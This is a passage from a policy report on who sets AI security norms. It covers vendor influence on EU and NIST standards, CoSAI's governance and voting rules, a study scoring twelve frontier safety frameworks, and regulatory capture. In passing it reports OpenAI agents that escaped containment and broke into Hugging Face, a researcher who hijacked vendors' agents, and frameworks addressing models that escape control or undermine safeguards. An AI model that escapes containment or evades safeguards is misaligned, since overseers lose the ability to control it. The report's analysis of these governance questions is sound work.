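Public bodies also rely on vendors' staff. The AI Act leaves much technical detail to standards from a joint committee of the European organisations CEN and CENELEC. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society. Microsoft and IBM had four members each. The group's choice of subject isn't neutral, but anyone can check its count of affiliations.

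The count measures access rather than influence. National standards bodies, not individual companies, cast the final votes on European standards. Consumer groups and trade unions have a right to take part but can't vote. Taking part requires years of mostly unpaid meetings, which Microsoft can afford more easily than a consumer group can. The committee still hadn't finished many of the standards for high-risk systems in July 2026, and the EU postponed the rules for those systems partly to give companies time to apply the standards. Companies gained from the delay, but that doesn't show they caused it, because committees that work by consensus are often late.

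Vendors also contribute to NIST's work. Two of the six people who wrote its 2025 guide to attacks on AI, which this report used earlier as a non-vendor comparison, were from Robust Intelligence, an AI security company that Cisco had bought. Some agreement between NIST's list and vendors' lists may therefore reflect shared authorship. But the guide also warns that existing defences offer no firm guarantee against these attacks, a warning that could make such defences harder to sell.

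Vendors can openly state in submissions to the US government how they would like to divide responsibility. In its March 2025 response to a White House consultation on AI policy, Google argued that a model's developer often "has little to no visibility or control" over how others use it, and so shouldn't be responsible for their misuse. This is true of an application's permissions, and it matches Google's decision to make customers responsible for rogue actions, but it is a poor argument about flaws that arise in training.

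Defenders of industry's role in setting standards usually cite its technical expertise, which is a convincing reason to involve companies in questions like how to test a model or protect its weights. Few people outside the large AI companies have trained a leading model or defended one against serious attackers, and a committee without staff from those companies might require something impossible, such as complete immunity to prompt injection. Expertise is a weaker reason to involve them in deciding who should tell customers about a model change or who should pay for a leak, because an insurer or a consumer lawyer knows as much about those questions as an engineer does.

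The EU's Code of Practice partly separated these roles. Independent experts wrote it, while providers, civil society groups and other specialists commented on several drafts. Providers also had their own workshops with the drafters. The finished Code still lets each provider propose which risks are acceptable, and the AI Office would need enough experts of its own to judge those proposals. The drafters urged the Office to recruit as Britain's AI Security Institute does, by directly approaching people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and paying well above normal government salaries.

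## Should AI vendors lead in setting security norms?

Regulators try to hire from AI companies because those companies hold much of the knowledge that AI security depends on. That knowledge is also the main argument for letting vendors lead, which would mean they choose which risks a framework lists, write the duties it sets out and decide when it is ready. The argument is stronger for letting vendors write the technical parts than for letting them decide who has which duties.

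### What do vendors bring?

Vendors can see attacks and model behaviour that outsiders can't. Microsoft sees far more attacks than any one customer could, and only a company that trains models can find out which training methods make them resist planted instructions. But vendors don't always report the problems they know about. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all paid a researcher for showing how to take over their agents, then published no advisory. Outsiders also find serious problems, as Dragos did when it discovered that three inference providers had been hacked. Vendors' knowledge is therefore as good a reason to make them share it as to let them lead in setting security norms.

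Vendors can also work quickly. Google security executives Adkins and Venables (2024) argued in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that AI needs standards that can keep up with its growth. CoSAI published six papers between September 2025 and May 2026. Its paper on the Model Context Protocol appeared in January 2026, the same month NIST's AI centre asked for public comments on securing agents. But the British government published its code of practice 16 months before CoSAI's framework on shared responsibility, and the code already covered model changes and retraining on customers' data. These few cases suggest that a vendor coalition describes new attacks faster than it agrees on its members' responsibilities.

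A vendor can build a norm such as encryption into its product as a default setting, which protects every customer, including those who never read a paper about it. Databricks supplies 17 of its 73 controls this way. The same power over its product let Microsoft restrict a crucial log to customers with a premium licence.

Finally, vendors lose sales if customers distrust AI. In CoSAI's *Making AI Systems Secure for All*, Microsoft's Yonatan Zunger promises to work towards industry standards, and Shaun Khalfan, PayPal's head of information security, wants to help shape them. Both statements are promotional, though PayPal mainly uses AI, so a wish to sell models can't explain its support. But the fear of losing sales does little to protect the insurer's claimants, who aren't the provider's customers.

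### A norm that began with one vendor

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, other AI companies promised governments that they would publish similar documents, now usually called frontier safety frameworks. Twelve companies had done so by late 2025, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The EU's Code of Practice and California's law on advanced AI now call for these frameworks too, so one company's policy became a legal duty in little more than two years.

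Governments did much to spread the practice of publishing frameworks, but six companies that had promised one, including France's Mistral, hadn't published it. China's Alibaba and DeepSeek had never promised one.

Frontier safety frameworks set out what the provider itself will do, whereas Google's and Databricks' security guidance is mostly instructions for other organisations. The frameworks also deal with catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes human control, rather than with leaked claim files. They show how firmly vendors bind themselves when they write the rules, but not whether a vendor's customer guidance is fair.

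### How firmly do vendors bind themselves?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company got 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

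Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Microsoft and Amazon 18% each. Cohere, a Canadian model developer, came last with 8%. The last column of the table gives the score of an imaginary company that copied the best promise any of the twelve made on each criterion.

| Part of the framework | Median | Highest score | Best promises combined |
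|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The 54% is the most useful figure because a company can't easily call a promise impractical when a competitor has already made it. It could dismiss a low score more easily, by saying that nobody can run an AI lab like a nuclear plant. The gap is widest in governance. G42, for example, promises an external audit every year, while seven of the twelve frameworks don't provide for internal audits at all. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

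Stelling and colleagues also found that the companies' measures against losing control of a model were mostly plans for research. Seven months later, OpenAI failed to contain its agents, and they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had scored highest for identifying risks, and its framework already listed a similar risk, that models might act independently for long periods or undermine safeguards.

The scores measure only published text, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, had promised to share evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria also check whether a company has a process, not how good the process is, so a company can earn credit for setting a danger threshold that is far too high. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the study, led the earlier work that the criteria come from. The paper discloses that their organisation,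 SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

Rankings also depend on what a rater counts. The study scored Meta one point above Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which considers more than these documents, gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, after the study. The evidence is enough to show that most of these companies promise little that an outsider could check, but a difference of a few points between two of them is not meaningful.

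California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. This gives the framework's promises some force, but it also makes vague ones safer to write, since a company that says it "may" pause development can hardly violate that commitment. An early draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final version, published a month after the model's release, left the thresholds out. The timing doesn't prove that xAI removed them because Grok 4 had exceeded them, but a company that writes its own limits is free to remove them for that reason.

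### What do critics object to?

Another objection to vendor leadership, besides weak promises, is that vendors choose a convenient agenda. CoSAI's charter (2024) included model theft, data poisoning and prompt injection, but left out misinformation, false answers, hateful content, bias, and the use of models to write malware or phishing messages. If the insurer's assistant invents a clause and a claimant loses a payment, the mistake falls outside the project. Members would probably have to start a new project to cover it, because OASIS's *Open Project Rules* (2022) let a project clarify or narrow its binding scope but never widen it.

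CoSAI can reasonably defend leaving false and offensive content out of its scope. Security teams have long left such content to other specialists, and the charter states the exclusions openly. Vendors such as Databricks also sell filters for hateful content, so a wish to sell products doesn't explain why the charter excludes it. However, the exclusions match the flaws that vendors most often refuse to accept in their disclosure policies, notably false answers. This match could reflect self-interest or the same professional habit of treating content as a separate field.

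Critics also worry about the effect on smaller rivals. A developer with 50 employees has to manage the same kinds of risk as Google but has far fewer people to write the documents. Cohere and Magic, both much smaller than Google, were among the three lowest scorers in the study of frontier frameworks. If large customers began to demand a detailed framework, the companies that already had one would have an advantage.

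However, a rule can burden small companies unintentionally. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, describe two economists who found that American safety and environmental rules burdened small firms more, and who concluded that larger firms had used the rules against them. Carpenter and Moss object that this infers an intention from an effect. Vendor guidance may even help small companies, which can read it for free instead of paying a consultant. CoSAI also gives its smallest members the same vote as Google.

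The people an AI system harms, such as the insurer's claimants, have almost no say in setting these norms. CoSAI offers its lowest rate to universities, non-profit trade associations and some government agencies, but its price list doesn't mention consumer groups, which would presumably pay by headcount as companies do. CoSAI does have CyberPeace on its board and lets anyone comment on its work, but commenters don't get a vote, and few claimants will follow a technical discussion on a software site.

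The last objection, that voluntary norms delay law, predates AI. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the federal railroad commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although that supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would shield the railroads from harsher laws. A voluntary AI framework could shield vendors in the same way.

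So far, vendors' frontier frameworks seem to have shaped the law more than they delayed it. The EU and California built legal duties on these frameworks, but both let each company write its own. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of companies' work on AI ethics, warns of "legal endogeneity", in which the law comes to accept what companies already do as compliance.

### When does influence become regulatory capture?

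Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as an industry intentionally and repeatedly directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. By this definition, a vendor writing a one-sided framework isn't capture, because no regulator is involved. Capture becomes possible when a public body turns the framework into a rule, or drops a rule because the framework exists.

Carpenter and Moss require three things to show capture: an account of the public interest that could be proved wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest, and deliberate industry action strong enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. Olney's letter fails this test because it records only what one lawyer expected from the commission.

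Suppose a regulator drafts a rule requiring providers to give customers 30 days' notice of a model change, but the final rule only requires them to keep a record. To establish regulatory capture, an investigator would first have to show that notice serves the public, for example because an insurer needs the time to test its assistant and the delay puts little burden on providers. The two versions would show the shift, and letters and meeting notes might show that providers asked for it and that the regulator adopted their wording. If the regulator had instead dropped the notice period so that providers could repair dangerous flaws at once, the case for capture would be weak, even though providers benefited.

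Nobody has published proof of this kind about AI security rules. The nearest evidence is expert opinion. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a way companies influence AI policy, and 13 named advocacy. Agenda-setting includes steering attention towards some problems over others and supplying the default standards. Vendor frameworks can do both, but the interviews don't show that any particular rule changed as a result.

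Opponents of regulation also raise the problem of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers rushing to protect the public will turn to dominant technology companies for expertise, though those companies have a stake in the outcome. R Street, a free-market think tank, argues that campaigns to control new technologies give lobbyists chances to skew the rules. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that AI companies might capture a central regulator, but so might lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, whose interests AI threatens. These are good reasons not to assume that a public body will be neutral, but they don't show that vendors would do better on their own.

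Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one, from weak capture, where the rule still does some good. A weakly captured rule should be repaired, and the same reasoning applies to vendor frameworks. Even a skewed division of duties is better than none, so changing who controls CoSAI's document makes more sense than discarding it.

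### How could others share control?

Five changes would keep vendors' knowledge while limiting their control. CoSAI already has parts of some of them.

| Change | What it would do | Does CoSAI have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for customers and the public | Let others block a one-sided document | No reserved seats, though some customers and universities have joined as sponsors |
| Published conflicts of interest | Show which contributors sell what a document recommends | OASIS's project rules don't require it |
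| Outside review of the risk list | Reveal missing risks | Partly, through open comment and a few non-sponsors on its technical committee |
| Mandatory duties for providers | Bind vendors that don't agree | No, this takes a law or a contract |
| Independent audit | Check whether companies keep their promises | OASIS's project rules don't provide for it |

Sponsors have votes on CoSAI's governing board, and the technical steering committee has one, according to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*. The committee has appointed seats for academic, non-profit and government bodies. In March 2025 the board voted unanimously to invite OWASP, which became the first non-sponsor to hold a seat, according to Rob van der Veer's *CoSAI welcomes OWASP!* (2025). But the committee only advises the board, and its members share that single vote. The chairs of both bodies work for vendors. CoSAI lists Google and Cisco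 employees as leading the board, and IBM and Anthropic employees as leading the committee.

To approve a specification, the board needs what OASIS calls a special majority, in which at least two-thirds of eligible members vote yes and no more than a quarter vote no. The board has 45 votes, one for each of the 44 sponsors and one for the committee's representative, so 12 no votes would block a specification. The universities, CyberPeace and the three companies that mainly use AI have nine votes in total, so they would be two short even with the committee's vote.

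Ten consumer groups with 10 to 99 employees each could close that gap by joining for a total of $63,000 a year, less than a single premier sponsor pays. The board would then have 55 votes, and non-vendors would hold 19, more than the 14 needed for a veto. They would have to vote together, which universities with vendor funding might not do. Somebody other than a vendor should also pay the consumer groups' fees. A veto can stop a bad specification but can't add a missing risk, and CoSAI can publish less formal documents without a special majority.

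Under OASIS's standard licences, board members promise not to enforce their patents against anyone who implements an approved specification. But its project rules don't require contributors to declare that their employer sells a control the document recommends, although a committee could set its own rule. A column in each control catalog naming the contributors who sell the control would take almost no effort to add. Nearly everyone in a coalition of vendors would have something to declare, so the column would help readers judge the advice without changing who writes it. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, draws on the history of tobacco, drug and oil companies and recommends binding conflict-of-interest rules for contacts between companies and governments.

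CoSAI's drafts are fairly open to outside review. OASIS requires public archives, and contributors get at least 14 days' notice before the board votes on a release. But a specification gets a formal public review only when it is a candidate to become an OASIS standard. The MOSAIC group, which brings CoSAI together with NIST and OWASP, could widen the review, but its purpose is to align existing guidance. Aligning it would save security teams time, as the Center for Internet Security argues, but it could also leave readers with fewer independent lists to compare with the vendors' own.

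A better arrangement would let outside groups propose risks and require CoSAI to answer each proposal in writing. An insurers' association might propose unannounced model changes, and a privacy group might propose training on customers' conversations. CoSAI could still reject a proposal, but it would have to give a reason that others could examine. The outside groups would need experts whom vendors don't pay, and Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding for this purpose.

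Unlike these changes to what vendors write, mandatory duties and audits affect what vendors do. *Minimum Viable Ethics* recommends that lawmakers set standards together with academics, civil society and industry, and attach penalties. Vendors would still have an important role. For instance, a law could require notice before a model change and let vendors work out how to give it without delaying urgent repairs.

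Audits would show whether a provider does what it promises, which Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell from the frameworks. In the version of its framework that they scored, Anthropic promises an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its procedures, not of whether they worked. The card industry's experience also suggests that a company shouldn't choose its own auditor. A regulator could instead appoint auditors, paid from a common fund that providers contribute to. An auditor with access to OpenAI's test systems might have noticed before the Hugging Face break-in that the agents weren't properly isolated.
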